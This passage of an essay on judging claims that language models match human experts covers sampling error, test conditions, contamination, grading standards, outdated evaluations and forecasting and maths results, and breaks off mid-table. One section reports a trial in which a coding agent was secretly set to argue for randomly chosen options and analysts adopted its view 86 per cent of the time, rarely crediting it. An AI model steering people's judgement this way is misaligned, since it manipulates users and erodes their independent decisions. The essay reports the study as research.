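Experts' time is expensive, so people usually answer fewer questions than models do. On *ArchitectureIQ*, each researcher answered 50 questions and the leading models answered 500. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions one could ask, the 95 per cent interval for a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The best researcher scored 66 per cent on 50 questions. The standard error of that score is the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 / 50, or about 0.067, and doubling it gives a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. The model scored 76 per cent on 500 questions, which gives a margin of about 4 points. The margin for the gap between the scores is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 14 points. The model could therefore be anywhere from 24 points ahead to 4 points behind. It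 would help to score the model on the same 50 questions the researcher answered, because an unusually hard set would then lower both scores.

Results on part of a test are even less certain. If 17 of the 50 questions were of one type, a score of 11 out of 17 (65 per cent) would be uncertain by about 23 points. The best researcher's apparent lead over the models on architecture is based on only 22 questions. A score of 65 per cent on those would be uncertain by about 20 points, so the lead is no evidence that people are better at such questions.

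Choosing the best of ten people after seeing their scores biases the comparison in the human's favour. Suppose all ten researchers were equally skilled and each would get 51 per cent right in the long run. On 50 questions, their scores would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The highest of the ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 62 per cent, even though that researcher was no better than the rest. Real researchers differ in skill, but much of the difference between 51 and 66 per cent could still be luck.

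Researchers can keep luck from inflating the best person's score by choosing that person on one set of questions and reporting their score on another. Metaculus chose its team of bots this way. The best of many models benefits from luck too, but much less when each has answered 500 questions. The average of all ten researchers is also more reliable than the best researcher's score, because it is based on 500 answers. The models' 25-point lead over that average is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, although ten people are a small sample of a profession.

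### Should the conditions be equal?

Equal conditions make it easier to see who judges better. Instructions are the simplest to equalise. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format, from which a program produces both the web page that people see and the prompt that models receive. Time, information and tools are harder to equalise, because taking something away from an expert may take away part of the skill. For example, investors who normally meet a founder had to judge Kickstarter projects from 500 words of text. Their results show who makes better use of a short text, but are weaker evidence about whom a fund should trust with its money. To decide whom to trust, it is fairer to let each side work as it normally does and to report what each costs.

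The number of attempts also complicates comparisons, because asking a model the same question thirty times is not like asking thirty people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments of how likely one event was to follow from another, such as worse traffic than usual after a highway accident. For each of 210 such inferences, it collected 25 to 30 human ratings and 30 ratings from each of eight reasoning models. A model's ratings of an inference almost never varied as much as people's did. Repeated runs can remove a model's occasional mistakes, but they add little of the variety of opinion that helps a human team outperform its members.

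In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone uses a distinction from linguistics to explain why unequal conditions matter. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies apparently know that things fall, since in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys, because they can't control their hands well.

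Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways of removing such obstacles when comparing people with machines, and illustrates them with image-recognition networks.

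1. **Give the machine a human limitation.** Tiny changes to a picture, too small for people to see, can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers made the network look through a simulated retina, an attack had to add visibly dog-like features to succeed, and these also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
2. **Give people a machine's limitation.** Networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or a bagel, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to pick from such labels chose the network's answer more often than chance would predict.
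3. **Give each side its own version of the task.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which researchers had selected using people. On patches selected using networks, their accuracy collapsed too.

Firestone found one difference that none of the possible obstacles explained. Nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone took this failure as a real gap in what those networks could do.

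When language models are compared with experts, the test conditions often hold back the human. Huang and colleagues had their student write some replies directly and others after filling in the step-by-step analysis they had designed for models. The student averaged 6.40 out of 10 on the direct replies and 6.13 on the others, and they think the steps made the replies stiff. This is a small drop in one person's scores. But if expert intuition works by recognition, as Simon thought, making experts spell out their reasons may well understate what they can do. Models can have the reverse problem, since a model that has to answer in one token may fail at something it could do with a page of reasoning.

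A system can also score well without the skill a test is meant to measure. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an older system that learned to recognise malignant skin tumours in photographs. One of its important cues was the presence of a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. Its score was valid for similar photographs, but a clinic that took photographs without rulers would have had no reason to expect the same accuracy.

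### Could the model have seen the answers?

A model can also score well without the skill being tested if the test questions or answers are in its training data or search results, a problem called contamination. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the future, as ForecastBench does, or by keeping the tasks secret, as TasteVal does. Neither is possible with a famous old dataset, but researchers can disguise the data and see whether the result changes.

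*Inference after coding agents* (2026) examined whether AI agents choose the analysis that gives the most striking result, and checked whether recognising the data affected that choice. One dataset came from a well-known paper by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. Claude named the paper in 18.7 per cent of its logs, and may have recognised it in others without writing that down. GPT-6.1 Sol never named it. The researchers then changed the names, years and scales in the data and ran Claude again. It still showed no significant tendency to pick striking results, so recognising the paper does not seem to have caused its restraint.

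Experts may also have seen the answers. A physician who reads the *New England Journal of Medicine* every week may remember a published case, and a study that checks only whether the model has memorized the cases would miss this.

### Three standards of correctness

The most reliable way to check a judgement is to compare it with what later happens, but this can mislead when people act on the judgement. If a nurse suspects that a baby has an infection and doctors give antibiotics at once, the baby may never become seriously ill, and a careless study would count the warning as a false alarm. Outcomes may also be missing for the cases that matter most. A company learns how well the people it hired do their jobs but not how well the rejected candidates would have done, so it can't score a model that would have hired someone else.

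When there is no outcome to check answers against, researchers often score them by agreement with a panel of experts. This limits the score of anyone more accurate than the panel, because they lose a point for each correct answer where the panel is wrong. A model that improved from copying the panel to answering correctly would appear to get worse.

Researchers should at least measure how closely a second group of people agrees with the panel, since it is unfair to expect a model to agree with the panel more than other people do. Kamath and colleagues gave 30 of their inferences to new participants, whose average ratings ranked the inferences almost exactly as the first group's had (correlation 0.98). The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Doctors' panels penalised a similar habit in the script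 concordance test. The people in Kamath's study also disagreed most about the inferences in the middle, so a panel is a weaker guide on uncertain questions, where good judgement is most useful.

Wu and colleagues made a similar check on a much larger scale. In experiments that used only text, the answers of one half of the participants explained 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's average answers. The best of 50 models explained 59 per cent, so noise in the human answers accounts for little of the models' shortfall. Agreement is a sensible standard for these experiments because many ask questions with no right answer, such as how much blame each of several people deserves. In medicine or law, a model with the same shortfall could be worse or better than the panel, and someone would have to look at cases with known outcomes to find out which.

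The third standard is what raters prefer. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes an OpenAI test in which experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed realistic tasks from their own industries. Each task would take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts and AI systems did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing who had produced them. This is a good design because the graders know the work and can't deliberately favour their own side. But they can only reward what they notice, and if they have much less time, they may miss a mistake that would take four hours to find.

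Raters may also reward length and fluency. In the study of awkward messages, the leading models clearly beat the student on written analysis of the other person's motives but lost on the replies. The marking scheme gave full marks for analysis that was accurate and showed deep insight, and the models wrote longer and more varied analyses than the student. The models may have understood more, but they may also have written down more of what they understood, while the student just wrote a good reply.

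Raters also tend to favor answers that agree with their own opinions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained why they preferred one AI advisor to another, and 31 of them mentioned that it matched their own views, values or choices. These people were not experts grading work, but expertise does not obviously protect a grader from the same tendency.

Replacing human raters with models is cheaper but introduces its own bias. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) summarises a paper by Serafin Grundl in which economists and three AI systems estimated the same causal effects. The typical estimates were similar, though the economists produced more extreme ones. AI reviewers then ranked all three AI systems above the economists, whichever model did the reviewing. The economists' extreme estimates are a reason to take that ranking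 seriously. But the AI reviewers may share the bias towards AI prose that Musgrave warned about, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Planting a few dozen errors for them to find, or having people do a blind check, would show how far to trust them.

### Experts who already work with models

All these comparisons assume that the experts' judgements are their own. A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that this is becoming harder to ensure. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts faced four choices, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Unknown to the analysts,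 a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it had no influence. Some had taken a side before they heard the agent's view. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, these analysts switched sides in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

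The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation about whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it. When the agent favoured extending it, 54 per cent of analysts agreed, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending it, and this difference could be due to chance. However, the four earlier choices affected the numbers that the recommendation depended on. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips for those four choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

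The trial covered only one task, and Anthropic had deliberately made the agents favor one option more than they otherwise might, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts were not wrong to follow the agent, since both options were reasonable and those with no strong view lost nothing by accepting a good argument.

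Analysts who have picked up their agent's leanings are a misleading baseline for testing a model. Suppose a researcher measures how often a model agrees with these analysts, and the model has the same leanings as their agent. It would score 86 per cent even though neither option was better than the other. The model would appear to match expert judgement closely, when the experts had adopted the leanings it shares with their agent. Several teams that all work with the same model could also reach the same conclusion and appear to have confirmed it independently.

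Researchers can forbid experts to use AI, as TasteVal did, or use hidden text to catch those who use it anyway, as Csaszar and colleagues did. But the experts who are willing to work without AI may not be typical. In the Anthropic trial, 11 analysts chose to do the task without an agent, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Mediafax reports that the 11 also had less experience on average, so the trial can't show that the agent prevented errors. A study that recruited only people like them would make the model look better than it is. A safer study would report two baselines, one for experts working alone and one for experts with their usual tools, and describe who agreed to take part in each.

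### A checklist for reading claims

Anyone who reads that a model has or has not matched experts can ask:

1. Who were the people, how many took part, and had they practised this kind of judgement with feedback?
2. Is the human score an average, a team's or the best individual's? If it is the best individual's, did the researchers pick that person on the same questions?
3. How many questions did each side answer, and is the gap larger than the uncertainty?
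4. What time, information, tools and number of attempts did each side have? If the claim is about intuition, did the model answer without writing out its reasoning?
5. When did the people take the test, and could AI have influenced their answers?
6. Could the model have seen the questions or the answers?
7. Who or what decided which answers were correct? If it was a panel, how well do other experts agree with it? If it was raters, were they people, and could length or style have swayed them?
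8. Would a simple formula have done as well as the winner?

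## Does rapid progress make present comparisons misleading?

A comparison can be fair in all these ways and still be out of date by the time people read it. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives the example of an Oxford study in which people who asked AI about their health often got wrong advice. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by the time the study made the news, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2. People who read the headlines probably thought of the chatbot on their phones, which the researchers had not tested.

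Many people who follow AI closely object that researchers publish studies like these months or years after testing the models, and that readers then apply the results to language models in general. The objection holds only if this lag is real and large enough to change the studies' conclusions. There is much better evidence for the lag than for its effect on the conclusions. In the Oxford study, for instance, the wrong advice came mostly from the way people asked their questions, and a more capable model may or may not handle that better.

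### How old the tested models are

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 research records and found 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year, and in early 2026 the most common model in new papers was still GPT-4o, released in 2024.

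The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse gave a date for the tests. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If it took place a year before, the median gap shrinks to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, it was 3.52. The tested models were therefore behind, but perhaps by only a third of the headline figure. The gap is larger by the time someone reads a paper, because developers release new models after the tests.

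The papers seldom help readers allow for the lag. Of the abstracts, 52.5 per cent drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and this was becoming more common. Only 21 per cent of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, although in Kurtulush's study written reasoning more than doubled one model's score on school maths.

In medicine, the most rigorous studies test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 in spring 2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

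Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials. They found that 62 per cent of the trials tested a family of models that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other studies, though only 22 trials tested such a family. But slow trials could produce the same pattern, because a trial that starts with a current model and takes two years may well end with a discontinued one.

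If old models were the main reason that studies reach negative conclusions about AI, papers with negative conclusions should have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found no such difference. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available than those in positive papers, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 closer to 0.20 further away. A reader therefore can't dismiss a negative finding just because the model was old. However, the negative papers may have set harder tasks, so this result doesn't prove that newer models would have failed too.

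### Verdicts that lasted a few months

Only a later test of the same skill can show whether a judgment about language models still holds. In July 2025, de Neufville argued in "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", an essay in his newsletter *Telling the Future*, that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. The evidence at the time supported him. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions and found that they apparently beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

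In August 2026 de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters had become nearly as good as the best human forecasters, which fits the near ties in that year's contests with professionals. He still thinks his earlier statement was probably true when he made it, but he gave up one of his reasons for it after language models began to solve open problems in mathematics. He had suspected that they were the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge.

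Mathematics also has a test, First Proof, that expert referees have now graded twice. Run by mathematicians from Stanford, Harvard and other universities, it gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, in which four systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. About 30 specialists refereed the answers as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written them. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

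The best system was ProofCouncil, a scaffold built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, in which a ChatGPT model can consult other companies' models when it gets stuck. It solved six or seven problems, depending on how one counts borderline answers, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. Husain (2026) reported these results as a human victory in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

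The way the problems were chosen made it almost impossible for humans to lose. The organisers accepted only problems that a mathematician had already solved, and they tried them beforehand on several widely available models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The test was a good measure of what AI could do on hard problems, but not of how AI compared with people.

The report came out on 10 June, only nine days after the tests ended, but its result was soon out of date. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, each two more than in June. The cost of the whole round fell from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model. The new problems were probably no easier, since the limit on proof length had risen from eight pages to 12. But with only ten problems a round, two extra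 correct answers could be luck.

Comparisons with the first round, in February, are even less reliable. The models in that round together solved at least six of ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but nobody formally graded the answers or checked how much people had helped. In June, at least one system solved each of seven problems, so comparing the two totals would show almost no progress.

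Results outside the test leave little doubt that the improvement was real. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". In September, an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in 88 hours (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026).

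On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In early December, djbinder wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months.

### What progress refutes

Someone who writes that AI has failed to match experts may mean any of these:

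1. "This model fails." A particular version, with particular settings, did worse than the experts on a particular test.
2. "Models fail so far." No model available on a given date does as well as the experts.
3. "Models of this kind must fail." Something about the way language models work will keep them from matching the experts.

Later progress doesn't change the fact that a particular model failed. The people in the Oxford study got poor advice while using GPT-4o, regardless of how well GPT-5.2 would have advised them. Similarly, the claim that models have failed so far remains true of the date it was made, even if a later model succeeds. De Neufville could therefore change his mind in 2026 without having been wrong in 2025.

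A "so far" claim can be unfounded from the start if the researchers tested a weak model. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical paper in their collection tested a model behind the best available, and that about half the abstracts state their conclusions, favourable or not, about AI in general. Researchers could avoid the problem by naming the model and the test date in the abstract.

Progress can directly refute only the claim that models of this kind must fail, since one clear success is enough. One such claim was that a model can only restate what it has read, and solutions to open problems refuted it. De Neufville's suspicion that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting was a more cautious claim of the same kind.

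People can easily protect such a claim by changing what counts as "this kind". *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2025) compares the term "language models" to the ship of Theseus, which kept its name while its owners replaced it plank by plank. A few years ago, the term mostly meant a program that answered straight away. People now also use it for systems that reason for hours, search the web and consult other models. A critic can say that these systems are no longer mere language models, and an enthusiast can credit the model with what the scaffold did.

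The theorems that limit transformers without written steps show why the definition matters. No amount of progress will refute them, but developers got around the limit by letting models write the steps down, so anyone who concluded that AI would never solve such problems was wrong. The results in mathematics, by contrast, refute the claim that AI systems cannot do research mathematics, but they are poor evidence about intuition-like inference because they came from long reasoning and often from scaffolds.

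### "The next model will do it"

Enthusiasts can make their claims just as hard to refute. Whenever a model fails a test, they can reply that the next model will pass, and they can say the same again if that one fails. Such a prediction can be shown to be wrong only if it names a test and a date.

Naming a test in advance makes success on it harder to dismiss, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that people had singled out this result in advance as a warning sign. After earlier successes, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that objection does not apply to a problem people had chosen decades before. The people who chose it had set no deadline, however, so another fifty years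 without a proof would not have shown them to be wrong. Forecasters did give a date, and a week before the proof appeared they still expected it around 2035.

In November 2025 Toby Shevlane, who builds AI forecasters at Mantic, told de Neufville that within a few months it would no longer be clear that systems like Mantic's were worse than human professionals. The near tie between teams in Metaculus's spring contest seems to prove him right, but the professionals were still clearly ahead as individuals, and he did not specify which comparison would count.

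One prediction that could clearly fail is that by July 2027, a system any hospital can buy will name the correct diagnosis as often as the average of 20 specialists, to within three percentage points, on 500 new cases. It is also useful to attach a probability, because without one a person can repeat the same prediction after every failure and never admit that it has become less likely. Suppose someone gives each new generation of models an even chance of passing a test, whatever happened to the last one. The chance of five failures in a row would be 1 in 32, so after five failures that estimate would look much too high.

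### Uneven progress

First Proof also recorded a weakness that has persisted across generations of models. In June, referees found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but passed too quickly over the hardest ones. Several solutions to one problem followed the author's earlier paper almost line by line, including its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that referees would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human's work.

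By October the models cited earlier work much better, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The writing was still generally weak, and even ProofCouncil got negative marks for writing on a third of its answers.

A likely reason is that a program can check a formal proof, which gives developers unlimited training feedback, whereas no program can reliably judge whether an explanation is clear or gives fair credit. Some of the failures probably came from a lack of checking, since ProofCouncil raised the number of adequately cited solutions from four to seven with GPT-6 Astra as its base model. Other skills have not improved steadily either. GPT-6 Astra did worse than the much older GPT-4o on the *ArchitectureIQ* questions about network architectures.

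Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The gains in forecasting during the same year are evidence against such a narrow limit. But forecasts, like proofs, can be checked, so the gains fit the broader worry that models improve quickly where developers can score the answers and slowly where they can't, as in much professional judgement.

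Mathematics includes work of this sort too. Abouzaid and colleagues quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré: "It is by logic that we prove, but by intuition that we discover." They consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but admit they have no concrete plan for testing whether AI can find them. A score of nine out of ten therefore measures proving but not most of the work of discovery. The two overlap somewhat, since in June the AI systems sometimes found arguments that differed from the human ones, and one of these impressed the referees.

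### More solutions without more skill

A count of successes can also rise for reasons other than skill. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI subscriptions to work on open problems. The site opened on 26 November 2026 and reported 2,616 solutions within days. A program checks each proof, but some results turned out to be already known, and others were valid answers to questions that someone had mistranslated into the program's language. Many of the rest were about entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences, and few mathematicians had tried to solve those problems.

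The number of problems a model solves also depends on how many it is given. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these were full solutions, that another 27 per cent covered special cases, and that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems in all. Its model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given. That is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had left open, but a company could double the number of solutions by posing twice as many problems to the same model. OpenAI has not published a list of the failures, which would show what kinds of problem its model could not solve.

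These reasons cannot explain away the year's progress. Only 21 per cent of the 372 results were counterexamples, so a search for lucky exceptions accounts for few of them, and more attempts at easy problems would not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But First Proof's move from seven to nine is better evidence of how skill changes over time than Left to Solve's thousands, because First Proof's organisers fix the number of problems in advance, keep the solutions secret and publish the failures.

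### How long a result can be relied on

People choosing a system today need to know about the one they would use, which may not be the newest. A clinic that runs an older model learns more from a study of that model than from the latest record in mathematics. Systems from the same date can also differ greatly. In the October round of First Proof, every answer from a system based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, contained major errors. Referees found the system generally less capable than OpenAI's best model from the previous December.

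Reported failures also go out of date sooner than reported successes, because models improve quickly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that a new model family replaces an old one every six to nine months, the best First Proof score rose by two problems in four months, and forecasting bots closed most of their gap with professionals within a year. If a model has matched good experts on a fair test, however, some available system can do the task, and this will probably remain true. A particular new version may still do worse, so anyone who switches should test again.

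As a rough rule, a failure is good evidence about current models for about six months, and for less time where a program can check the answers. The six months count from when the researchers run the test, not when the paper is published. A randomised trial of a model that was already 21 months old at publication can still support the claim that this model fails, but it must be repeated with a newer model before it can support the claim that models have failed so far.

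Findings about people should last longer, because a new model does not change how accurately doctors diagnose or how much experts disagree with one another. Analysts' tendency to adopt their AI agent's preferences may also persist with newer models, although a more persuasive model could strengthen it.

The consequences of being wrong also matter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model without starting again, and a hospital could do the same on a small scale. It could set aside a few hundred of its own cases with known outcomes, have its doctors judge them once, and run each new model on them before adopting it. It could then safely act on this year's result and reverse the decision next year. A decision to stop training specialists would be harder to reverse, because replacing them would take a decade or more, so neither one good score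 nor the expectation of a better model is enough to justify it.

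## How can one tell whether a gap is closing?

To show that a gap is closing, researchers have to test both the models and the experts more than once and change as little as possible between tests. Suppose a hospital runs each new model on the same few hundred cases, which its doctors judged only once. The hospital will learn whether models are improving on those cases, but it may not learn whether they are gaining on its doctors, who may have improved since, partly by using AI themselves.

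Telling whether a gap is closing requires new questions in each round, about as hard as the old ones, which people and models answer at the same time. The rules on searches, tools and number of attempts should stay fixed, and there should be enough rounds that one lucky result does not determine the conclusion.

### What can pass for progress

New questions keep the answers out of a model's training data, but they may be easier than the old ones. A forecaster who knows the true chance of every event has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on coin flips and 0.09 on events with a 90 per cent chance. If one round consisted only of coin flips and the next only of the more predictable events, the forecaster's expected score would improve by 0.16 with no gain in skill. That is ten times the yearly improvement the Forecasting Research Institute measured for leading models on ForecastBench in 2025.

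One safeguard is to keep some old models in the test. If an unchanged model starts to score better, the questions have probably become easier. ForecastBench's correction for difficulty relies on this kind of overlap between question sets. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the institute could compare them only through other models that linked the two sets.

Human performance can change too. If this year's professionals are weaker than last year's, the gap narrows even though the models haven't improved. A fixed human baseline avoids that problem but misses any improvement in people, and the institute expects that superforecasters may become more accurate by using language models.

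Rules about tools can change how fast models appear to improve, as well as their scores. On one ForecastBench leaderboard, models see the market price and developers may add any tools. On another, models get no price and no tools. In the institute's October 2025 analysis, leading models improved on market questions by 0.015 Brier points a year on the first leaderboard and 0.036 on the second. Older models that saw the price could already score well by copying it, which left less room for later models to improve.

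Metaculus' *FutureEval* comes closest to a sound design. It keeps a leaderboard of models that all get the same prompt, separate from the contests in which developers may build whatever they want. Professionals answer some of the contest questions each season. The main weakness is that professionals and bots had only 99 questions in common in spring 2026, too few to measure a small gap precisely.

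Good Judgment has proposed an ongoing contest with regular updates, several question formats and time spans, and topics nominated by public and private decision-makers. This would better measure performance on the forecasts people need. It would also make it harder to keep the questions equally difficult from year to year, because decision-makers ask about whatever worries them that year.

### The projected date of parity

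In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected when AI would catch up on ForecastBench. The best score had been 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and was 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. The superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. The arithmetic is

yearly gain = 0.117 − 0.102 = 0.015

time to parity = 0.017 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 1.1 years

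Counting from October 2025, that puts parity in November 2026. The 95 per cent interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027, which is reasonably wide because the date is very sensitive to the yearly gain. A gain of 0.020 would bring parity forward to August 2026, and a gain of 0.010 would delay it to the middle of 2027.

The institute reported probable parity in July 2026, four months before the projection's central date. The projections for each type of question were also close. Bastani and colleagues had expected parity on dataset questions in June, and it came in May. They had expected parity on market questions in August, and Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters in July.

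The success is less clear-cut than the dates suggest, partly because the July announcement used an easier criterion. The projection gave the date when the scores would be equal, while the announcement said several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system can meet the second criterion while still scoring slightly worse than superforecasters.

The two ends of the trend line also concern different kinds of system. The institute ran its own models on basic prompts without access to the news. xAI let Grok search the web and posts on X, gave it a programming tool, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Averaging alone improves a Brier score. If repeated forecasts of the same question vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, averaging *n* of them lowers the expected score by

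σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)

If the eight forecasts typically vary by 10 percentage points, this comes to about 0.009, more than half of the year's gain. xAI did not say how much Grok's forecasts varied, so the real effect could be much smaller. But such additions can matter this much. Cassi's scaffold has a model reconsider any forecast that differs greatly from the market price, which improved the score by nearly 0.01.

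The July result therefore concerned only the kind of system at the end of the line. Ordinary language models were still well behind the superforecasters in September.

Scores from different dates also cannot be compared directly. In October 2025 the institute gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101, slightly better than the 0.102 it reported for Grok three months later. But the January leaderboard ranked Grok above all the institute's own models, so GPT-4.5's score must have worsened in the meantime, presumably as more questions resolved. The superforecasters' score also worsened, from 0.081 to about 0.085. Comparing GPT-4.5's October score with Grok's January score would therefore wrongly suggest that AI had stopped improving.

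### How other projections have done

Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the site's wider community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Bots and professionals nearly tied in a contest that spring, which makes the second date look much too late. But the projection accompanied a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt, while the contest allowed bots to use any scaffold.

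Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* helps to reconcile the two. In July 2026 it put the best scaffolded systems at about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the professionals at 36. AI was gaining 0.9 points a month, so these systems would catch up in about six months. The estimate assumes that a scaffold is worth nine months of model progress, or about 8 points. Without scaffolds, models would be 13 points behind and would need more than 14 months to catch up, which means autumn 2027. Metaculus's date for models without scaffolds is therefore still plausible. Its date for passing the wider community was slightly too early, since the best model was still approaching that level in May.

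People who relied on their own judgement have tended to expect slower progress than trend lines projected. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup at 15 per cent, and a bot won. These are few cases, but the trend lines have been more accurate so far.

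### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

When a test finds no significant difference, either the two sides are close or the test was too small to tell them apart. A contest with five questions would rarely find a significant difference, even if one side were much better. Metaculus warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the sides are equal. Before seeing any results, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then calculate a 90 per cent interval for the true difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, they can call the two equivalent. If any part lies outside, they cannot. (The interval is 90 per cent because the method combines two tests, one in each direction, that each allow a 5 per cent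 error.)

Wilson reports that the bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals in summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 90 per cent interval therefore runs from roughly 5.6 points behind to 5.0 points ahead. The same calculation for spring uses the interval Metaculus published.

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 90% interval | Equivalent within 3 points? | Within 5 points? | Within 6 points? |
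|---|---|---|---|---|---|
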